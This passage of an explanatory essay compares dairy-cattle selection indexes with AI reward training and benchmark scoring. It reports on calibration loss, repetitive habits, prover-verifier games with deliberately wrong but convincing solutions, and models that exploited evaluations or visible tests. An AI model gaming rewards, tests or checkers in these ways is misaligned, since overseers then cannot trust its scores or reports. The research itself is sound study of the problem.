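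USDA's example is a bull with a Net Merit of $1,171. His daughters should produce 114 pounds more butterfat per lactation than average, which adds $571 at $5.01 a pound. Extra protein adds $233, and 5.1 more months of productive life add $153. The index's main measure of fertility is the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of cows available for breeding that become pregnant in each 21-day period. With one extra point, cows conceive about four days sooner after calving. The bull is 0.1 points below average, which lowers his Net Merit by 60 cents at $6 a point.

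The index lets a gain in one trait offset a loss in another, so an extra 1.2 pounds of butterfat make up for a lost point of pregnancy rate. But the $6 assigned to that point understates what fertility is worth to a farmer, because farmers often cull cows that fail to conceive, and the index counts that loss under productive life.

### Correlated response

Selection for one trait also changes other traits that are genetically correlated with it. Geneticists call this a correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for the change in trait Y per generation when breeders select only for trait X:

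change in Y = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y).

Here i is the intensity of selection, which is 1 if the chosen parents are on average one standard deviation better than the rest of the population. Breeding from the best 38% of animals gives about that intensity. The symbol h is the square root of a trait's heritability, which is the share of the variation between animals that comes from their genes. The symbol r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y.

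Suppose milk yield has a heritability of 0.30, fertility has one of 0.04, and the genetic correlation is −0.35. With an intensity of 1, fertility changes by

1 × 0.55 × 0.2 × (−0.35) = −0.04 standard deviations a generation.

This decline is small relative to the total variation in fertility between cows, but most of that variation is not genetic. The genetic standard deviation is only a fifth of the total, so ten generations of selection lower fertility by 1.9 genetic standard deviations.

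Published estimates vary but are close to these values. Rauw and colleagues give heritabilities of 0.20 to 0.35 for milk. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* reports a correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and the number of days until a cow conceives, which is equivalent to about −0.35 between milk yield and fertility. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, but a correlation of only −0.18 between that rate and protein yield. If the correlation were −0.18 and the other values were unchanged, the loss over ten generations would be one genetic standard deviation instead of nearly two.

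### The decline in American Holsteins

Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield in American Holsteins rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019, *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*). Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive grew by about 30 days, though nobody was deliberately breeding for lower fertility.

Farm management also changed a lot in those 40 years, but a herd at the University of Minnesota helps separate its effects from those of breeding. From 1964 the university selected one line of Holsteins for milk and kept another without selection, and it managed both the same way. Yield rose and fertility fell in the selected line, as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected line. This is strong evidence that selection caused fertility to decline in that herd. The decline may still have been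 avoidable, because a feeding routine that suits a low-yielding cow may be inadequate for a high-yielding one.

Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of the two kinds of cattle. They estimate that selection affected about 40% of the genome, and they found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the affected regions. With so much of the genome affected, some overlap with fertility genes would be likely by chance. Their more telling result is that genetic variants in these regions were more likely than variants elsewhere to have opposite effects on milk yield and pregnancy rate.

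Breeding probably does not explain the whole national decline in fertility. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) estimates that genetic change lowered daughter pregnancy rate by 1.0 point between 1990 and 2000, equivalent to about four more days to conceive. The total increase was 30 days over 40 years, an average of seven or eight days a decade. Either the genetic decline had slowed by the 1990s, or something else also contributed.

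Other selection experiments had mixed results. Rauw and colleagues list three that compared the time from calving to conception in cows bred for high yield and in control cows.

| Experiment | Observations | Milk yield, selected and control | Days to conception, selected and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holsteins, 16 years | 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 kg | no significant difference in trend |
| Jerseys, 17 years | 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 kg | 110 and 99 |
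| Holsteins, 20 years | 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 kg | 217 and 74 |

The largest difference comes from an experiment with only 20 cows, so its size is very uncertain. The Jersey experiment is better evidence of a modest effect. Time to conception also depends on farmers, who may inseminate a high-yielding cow later or give her more chances to conceive before culling her.

Rauw and colleagues suggest that the traits compete for the animal's limited resources. In the first weeks after calving, a high-yielding cow usually needs more energy than she gets from her feed, so she draws on her body reserves. This shortage may delay ovulation. The explanation fits a review they cite. Data from before 1970 showed little or no association between yield and fertility, but studies from after 1975, when yields were higher, more often found that higher yield went with lower fertility. If so, a genetic correlation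 can change within a breed, and one that looks harmless can become harmful as selection continues.

### Fertility enters the index

American breeders could not have given fertility a reliable weight for most of this period, because USDA had no national genetic evaluation of it until 2003. USDA added daughter pregnancy rate to Net Merit that August. The table shows each trait's percentage of the total weight in USDA's main economic index at the time.

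| | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100 | 74 | 55 | 35 | 39 |
| Productive life | 0 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Other traits | 0 | 6 | 27 | 32 | 46 |

Most other countries also left fertility out for a long time. Canadian Dairy Network's *Breeding Objectives in Different Countries* summarises a survey by the geneticist Filippo Miglior from the early 2000s. National indexes gave production 59% of the weight on average, and health and reproduction 13%, though Denmark gave health and reproduction 37%. Canada, Spain, Italy and Japan gave female fertility no weight at all. Ten years earlier, Britain, France, Germany, Israel and New Zealand had selected for production alone. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that Holstein fertility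 has improved genetically in the Nordic countries, which included it in their indexes early.

VanRaden predicted that if breeders selected on the 2003 index, daughter pregnancy rate would rise by 1.0 points over the next decade, after falling by as much in the 1990s. Milk yield would still rise by 1,082 kg, almost the same as the 1,092 kg of the 1990s, partly because he expected breeders to test more bulls more accurately. The correlation of −0.35 between yield and fertility is also weak enough that many bulls have daughters that are both productive and fertile, and an index that counts both traits helps breeders find them.

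### Why the trend turned

The genetic trend in fertility turned, but most of the improvement came several years after 2003. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the trend went from close to zero to large and favourable after breeders began to use genomic selection in 2008. Breeders previously had to wait for a bull's daughters to calve before they could judge him accurately, but with genomic selection they can estimate his merit from his DNA soon after he is born. The average age of breeding bulls' fathers when their sons were born fell from about seven years to under two and a half. Annual genetic gain rose by 50–100% for yield, and threefold to fourfold for traits with low heritability, such as fertility.

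Genomic selection cannot explain the reversal by itself, because it speeds up progress towards whatever breeders select for. In 1998 Rauw and colleagues warned that new DNA techniques would make harmful side effects appear faster if breeders kept selecting mainly for production. The reversal therefore probably needed both the new weight on fertility and genomic selection. No comparison separates their effects, because the whole national herd had access to both.

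Farmers also changed how they managed breeding, and many now use timed insemination, in which hormone treatment lets them inseminate cows on a schedule instead of watching for signs of heat. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen since 2000 by more than the genetic trend, which indicates that management made a large difference. The new index also cannot explain any improvement in cows' fertility before about 2006, because a calf conceived when it appeared in August 2003 would have been born in 2004 and would not usually have had her own first calf until then.

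Genes still affect fertility on farms with modern management. In a study described in the same review, herds used one breeding programme for all their cows. First-time mothers in the top quarter for genomic pregnancy rate conceived after 165 days, compared with 195 days for those in the bottom quarter. Among older cows the figures were 140 and 176 days.

### How much weight an added trait needs

A trait can keep declining after breeders add it to the index if its weight is too small. Suppose breeders know every animal's genetic merit for milk and fertility exactly, and the correlation is again −0.35. With both traits measured in genetic standard deviations, fertility stops falling only if its weight is at least 0.35 times that of milk. At that weight, milk yield improves about 6% more slowly than under selection for milk alone. If fertility's weight is only 0.1 times that of milk, fertility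 still falls at about three quarters of its former rate. The two-task model gives the same threshold for a teacher with two rewarded tasks, with γ in place of the size of the genetic correlation.

The 2025 version of Net Merit may give daughter pregnancy rate too little weight to prevent a decline. USDA expects the rate to fall by about 0.2 points a decade, which would delay conception by less than a day. The value of a point fell from $17 in 2003 to $6, partly because separate measures of conception rate now account for the costs of insemination. USDA also notes that where farmers use timed insemination, some differences in pregnancy rate reflect their decisions rather than the cows' fertility. It expects the share of inseminations that succeed to rise by about two points a decade, so the decline in pregnancy rate does not mean that overall fertility is getting worse.

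USDA publishes another version of the index for grazing herds, which need their cows to calve in the same season. This version values a point of daughter pregnancy rate at $17.30, and selecting on it at the same pace would raise the rate by about 0.4 points a decade. The cows and the genetic correlations are the same, so the change in direction comes from the higher weight.

### When leaving a trait out does no harm

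If the correlation in the worked example were +0.35 instead of −0.35, selection for milk alone would raise fertility by 1.9 genetic standard deviations in ten generations. In practice, some side effects of selection are favourable. Rauw and colleagues found that cows bred for higher yields tend to have more mastitis (an udder infection) and leg problems, but fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs.

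When an index combines several traits, its effect on an omitted trait depends on that trait's correlation with the whole index. Net Merit already included productive life before 2003, and fertile cows tend to stay in the herd longer. The 2000 version gave no weight to daughter pregnancy rate, and VanRaden calculated that the trait's correlation with the index was 0.00. Selection on that version should therefore have roughly halted the genetic decline in fertility. Difficult births had no weight either, but their correlation with the index was slightly negative, so they should have become rarer.

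Such protection works only if breeders follow the index. USDA added productive life to the index in 1994, but fertility kept declining during the 1990s. VanRaden says that many breeders were slow to adopt or emphasise the new traits.

Breeders have records from millions of cows, so they can often check for side effects in advance by calculating how an omitted trait correlates with the index, provided someone records that trait. USDA says that animal welfare may be a goal of society, but Net Merit gives it no monetary value. The index includes resistance to six diseases, which improves welfare as well as profit. But if an aspect of a cow's comfort affects neither profit nor any recorded trait, breeders cannot tell whether selection is making it better or worse.

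## Experiments on training AI models with a single reward

To train a language model (a system that writes text), developers have it write several answers to the same question and give each answer a reward. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, which usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes hybrids, which run tests and then use a learned model to judge style, explanation or safety. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If four answers to an arithmetic problem get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the two correct ones. It also becomes more likely to copy their other features, such as their length and how sure they sound.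 A feature that isn't rewarded can therefore become more common if it tends to appear alongside one that is.

Some bad results of this training have causes other than omission. Reward models' tendency to favour long answers is misweighting, and tampering with tests is exploitation. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on models that exploited the evaluation system or visible test cases instead of doing the task. They also warn that a symptom, such as quality falling while the score rises, doesn't identify its cause. Experiments that measure a quality the reward could not register give better evidence of omission.

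### Confidence when only correct answers count

A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confident and hesitant mistakes both get 0, so the reward doesn't measure calibration. GPT-4 (2023) became less well calibrated during post-training, the later stages of training, which include learning from human preferences. Before post-training, the probability it gave to an answer on a multiple-choice test closely matched the answer's chance of being right. Afterwards the match was much poorer. Post-training has several parts, and this comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

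*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version that was also trained on preferences between answers. The preference training used no separate reward model, so this is only indirect evidence about rewards.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a correctness reward directly on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. Each of the 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then asked the model for answers and its confidence in each one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so a model that states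 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the correctness reward, which did not reward calibration, seems to have improved calibration on the trained task. The calibration error fell because the model was right more often. The figures suggest that the model also became certain of every answer. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, and this sum rose from 93% before training to 100% afterwards. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong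 ones. On other tasks, where accuracy hardly rose, the extra certainty made calibration worse.

The reward for correctness could not improve how well the model stated its confidence, because the model never had to state it during training.

### Solutions that people can check

A reward for the final answer also gives no weight to how the model explains it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions got longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

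The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably for solutions the model wrote before training, but they were slower and less accurate with later ones. The decline was largest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. Length may explain some of the decline, since a long solution is hard to read in 45 seconds however clear it is, and contractors with more time might have done better.

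Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found mixed results across 40 kinds of reasoning task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for correct answers and gave its written reasoning, with the answer removed, to a second model. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer with or without seeing the question. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. They also cut the reasoning short at different points to see whether Qwen's own answer changed. On 19 tasks, its answer depended less on the reasoning after training.

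Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and the equations of lines, which helped it find the answer and gave a reader steps to check. In matrix manipulation, it found shortcuts, and its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both vague and unused, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar or better accuracy.

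These results fit the two-task model. When an AI needs its reasoning to get the answer, the two tasks are complementary, and rewarding answers also improves the reasoning. When it can get the answer without the reasoning, the reward gives it no incentive to reason clearly. The reader in these tests was another AI model, so the tests don't show how well people could follow the reasoning.

### Skills outside the training

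A reward based on one kind of task gives no weight to others. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small models to give correct answers, then tested them on similar tasks and on different ones. The table shows average accuracy before and after training.

| Model and training task | Similar tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.2% to 56.9% | 43.5% to 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6% to 66.6% | 51.4% to 47.2% |
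| Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.2% to 59.5% | 46.0% to 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions combining several facts | 39.1% to 56.3% | 45.4% to 39.5% |

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B got better at other tasks after training on mathematics but worse after training on questions that require combining facts. When Damani and colleagues trained the same model on similar material, mathematics again improved accuracy on other tasks (from 47.8% to 52.5%), but training on questions that require combining facts hardly changed it. The two studies used different sets of other tasks, so the average decline in the first may reflect skills that the second hardly tested.

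Developers can limit such side effects with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, like the one in Marklund and colleagues' theory. The penalty gives some protection even to skills that nobody has listed. Damani and colleagues did not use one.

### Variety

Variety is hard to include in a reward because it is a property of many answers together. A reward model that scores one story at a time cannot detect whether the last thousand were also set in space. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on repetition. Kirk and colleagues studied how preference training affects the diversity of outputs, and Xu and colleagues measured the lack of variety in the plots of AI-written stories.

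Baldo and colleagues tracked repetition while training two copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one to write short stories and the other to reply to patients as a counsellor. Each copy was trained with a reward model suited to its task. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

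Repetition also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The story prompts came from an online forum, and the share of reasoning texts that named it rose from 1% to 59%. This resembles the correlated response in cattle, since the same model writes both the reasoning and the story.

The reward model probably gave "galactic" stories slightly more credit than they deserved, which is misweighting, and training reinforced the habit of writing them. Omission also helps explain why the habit could spread to nearly every story, because no story lost marks for resembling the others. Wang and Huang's distortion index would have helped little, since nobody would have thought to list "galactic".

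The reward model's scores kept rising while independent measures of quality rose and then fell. The story writer's score on a creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. The counsellor's score on MindEval, a test that uses simulated therapy conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Naturalness, which includes avoiding repeated phrases, fell much more than clinical accuracy. Other researchers can't fully repeat the counselling experiment, because its reward model and conversations are private.

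In a further experiment, Baldo and colleagues trained the counsellor on conversations with up to four of its replies, so the reward model's input included the counsellor's earlier replies. MindEval scores still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared. Including earlier replies was therefore not enough to prevent the problem, although the reward model still couldn't detect phrases the counsellor repeated across patients.

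### Adding the missing quality to the reward

The simplest remedy for an omission is to reward the missing quality too. Damani and colleagues did this for calibration with the formula

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. In general, an honestly stated probability p earns p², so the answer most likely to be correct also earns the most. In theory the model has no reason to give up accuracy for calibration.

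A reward for calibration alone would leave out accuracy. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would then score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, the maximum. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may learn to give such wrong answers under earlier methods that reward only calibration. Even the combined reward would favor the deliberately wrong answer if a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, because the honest answer would then average about −0.07.

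The combined reward cut the calibration error on the trained task from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. When the researchers asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell only to 0.34. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they first trained the model on 500 example analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suspect that the model had lost some of its earlier knowledge.

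Lee and Lee tested the same combined reward on three models trained on mathematics. Calibration improved in all three, but accuracy on similar tasks was lower than with the correctness reward, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for Llama-8B. On other tasks, accuracy was higher than with the correctness reward for two of the three models. The theory describes a model that has fully maximised its reward, and real training may stop well short of that. Lee and Lee were also testing a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

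Lee and Lee's method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. This recovers more than half of Llama-8B's lost accuracy and further improves calibration. But when the answer is correct, the extra term only penalises a difference between the model's confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. A model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is therefore not penalised if it reports full confidence in both. Lee and Lee find that confidence in the reasoning becomes more accurate, but they rely on another language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that this judge makes mistakes.

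Yu and colleagues added their two measures of reasoning to the correctness reward. They report that the reasoning improved on both measures and that the model was as accurate as one trained for correctness alone. But reasoning can score well on their sufficiency measure while leaving out necessary steps, as long as it leads the second model to the same answer. A model trained on this reward could therefore learn to write reasoning that leads to the answer without fully justifying it.

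### Clarity, minimum standards and separate jobs

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by adding a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model had to write solutions, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, that the verifier would rate as correct. In each round a new verifier learned from the solutions of earlier rounds.

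By the end of training, contractors could judge the honest solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The trained model also got many more problems right than the original, but it was less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

They compared rewards that enforce different minimum standards. The table shows what an honest solution earns when the verifier's average score is zero.

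| Solution | Verifier's score | Standard for clarity | Standard for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

The standard for clarity worked better. Training with the standard for correctness was less stable, possibly because honest and deceptive solutions developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped. The standard for clarity, however, rewards a correct but unconvincing solution less than a wrong one that is slightly more convincing than average. Such misweighting may explain part of the legibility tax.

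In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed using constraints as upper limits on each component of a combined reward, so that training stops increasing a component once further increases no longer help. This addresses exploitation of the components in the reward, but it doesn't protect qualities that the reward leaves out.

The verifier stood in for human readers. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and solutions were hard to read. With verifiers as powerful as the larger model, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Even a good verifier checks only whether a solution is right. A model could find an answer by a shortcut, write a clear and valid proof afterwards, and get a full score, so the reward still leaves out whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

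Another approach gives the two jobs to different models, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise for workers whose tasks compete. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problems unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. These appeared easier to check, and the system was no less accurate, but the researchers have not yet tested the rewritten solutions with people.

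### Rubrics and penalties that change

Developers increasingly use rubrics for tasks such as counselling, where no program can check the answer. In this approach, which Gunjal and colleagues (2025) helped develop, a language model marks each response against a list of criteria. A rubric can make the reward cover more qualities, and it lets people see which ones count. But Baldo and colleagues point out that it rewards only what its writers thought to include. They also cite a study in which psychiatrists using a shared rubric agreed poorly about AI responses, so listing a quality doesn't ensure that anyone can measure it well.

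A rubric doesn't necessarily protect variety either. It might give a counsellor marks for acknowledging the patient's feelings, asking about safety and suggesting a next step. A counsellor who did all three in the same words every time would get full marks, because the judge reads one reply at a time.

Baldo and colleagues instead kept the reward model and added penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses, looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one penalty to a list. Another model checked every response against the list, and each habit it found lowered the score by 0.5 points. A reply that scored 1.2 but showed three of the habits would end up at −0.3, below a plainer reply that scored 0.9.

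The table compares this method with training on the reward model alone. For each, it gives the peak benchmark score and the average score over the last quarter of training.

| | Counselling, peak | Counselling, late | Stories, peak | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties lowered the reward model's scores but improved the benchmark results. With the penalties, counselling replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without them. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but a different grader, Kimi K3, found a similar late advantage (4.05 against 3.59). Scores still fell a little after their peak, so the penalties slowed the decline but did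 not stop it.

Unlike a reward that scores each answer separately, this method compares responses to different prompts, so it can detect some losses of variety. But it reacts only after a habit has appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" at first grew just as it did without penalties, and fell only once a penalty covered it. The penalty then applied to every such reply, although an occasional "Okay" does no harm. The method may also miss the gradual loss of a useful behaviour, such as asking whether a patient is safe, because a missing question is harder to notice than a repeated phrase.

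Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses to its original set of roughly 30,000. In each new pair, one was a good response with none of the known habits, and the other had at least one of them. When they retrained the counsellor with the corrected reward model, the counsellor's MindEval score still rose and then fell. Most of the habits it picked up were new.

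## AI benchmarks, composite indices and release decisions

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores can shape a model even if nobody trains it on them, because developers also use them to choose training data, methods and the version they release. Those choices can favour models that lack a quality the scoring rule leaves out.

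### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most language model benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Guessing gives a higher expected score at any confidence above zero, so a model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain scores lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

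They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point and an abstention 0, while a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 75% the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 30% sure then expects

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points

from guessing, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.2 points and should answer. The two choices are equally good at exactly 75%.

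OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the published figures with penalties applied.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

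o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, both models would have scored better by refusing every question, but nobody had told them that wrong answers would lose points.

Kalai and colleagues think that adding a separate hallucination test would do little good, because a model that stops guessing loses points on most other benchmarks. They contrast this with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which a developer can test for and remove with almost no effect on other scores. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that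 contains false statements.

Scoring rules can explain only part of the problem. The same paper shows that hallucinations would arise from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Developers can also resist the incentive to reward guessing. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions and had lower accuracy than an older one, while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

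### Telling the model what an error costs

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different scoring rule would favour a method that reduces hallucinations. The test used four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. In this method, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

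With ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. The researchers then added the scoring rule to the text of each question, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error, and the method outperformed the plain model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, they asked the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the experiment does not show that abstaining helps when errors carry no penalty.

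The models abstained too rarely even when given the rule. They abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Some benchmarks record errors separately from unanswered questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes three grades, "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". But people often report only the accuracy figure, which Kalai and colleagues say SimpleQA's creators did not intend.

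Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has gone further by changing its main composite score, the Intelligence Index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 replaced three widely used tests with new ones that measure, among other things, whether models can recall facts without guessing. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a factual test called AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0.1, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

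If the two OpenAI models got the same results on this test as on SimpleQA, o4-mini would score 0.2 index points higher than the more cautious model on accuracy but 2.5 to 3.3 points lower on hallucinations, so its total would be lower. The range depends on whether the hallucination rate counts errors as a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't get right. A model that refused every question would get the full 5 points for avoiding hallucinations, more than o4-mini's total for the whole test.

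### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents (systems that work through tasks by themselves) on 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch, or proposed code change, and the benchmark runs tests on it. The tests don't check whether other people can read and maintain the code, which matters to the maintainers who decide whether to accept a patch.

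METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 tasks from two other large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then examined 15 patches by hand, four of which had passed, and considered none of the 15 ready to use. The table shows the share of patches with each kind of problem.

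| Problem | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

The patches that passed were much better at the main function, but not clearly better at anything else. In this sample, the test results were a poor guide to the qualities they left out. Four patches are too few for precise percentages, and the researchers, who did not maintain the projects, knew that an AI had written the code. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time a human developer had taken to do the whole task.

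METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a larger study, addressed some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches covered 95 problems, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary.

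The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted their patches on only about 21%, a gap of 35 percentage points. To allow for variation in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, which reduces the gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

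Some of these patches were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which means the tests were a poor proxy for something they were supposed to measure. More thorough tests could catch the second kind of fault but not the first.

METR does not claim the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. They might have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% acceptance rate for those patches too high. On the other hand, METR helped the models by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests.

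If developers had neglected code quality to raise test scores, the gap between test scores and approval rates would probably have grown over time. METR's adjusted test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference could be chance. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap narrowed. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so work on test results evidently did not prevent progress there.

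A stronger test of neglect would be to train similar models with and without a reward for code quality, then have maintainers review their patches. METR's comparison does show that a test score overstates how much of a model's code people could use without changes. The newest model it included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might do better.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that open-source developers often wrote their tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. METR found this to be rare in its sample, affecting one of 27 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

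### Nine tests in one index

An index that averages several benchmarks has the same omissions as those benchmarks and can introduce others. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%.

| Test | Category | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
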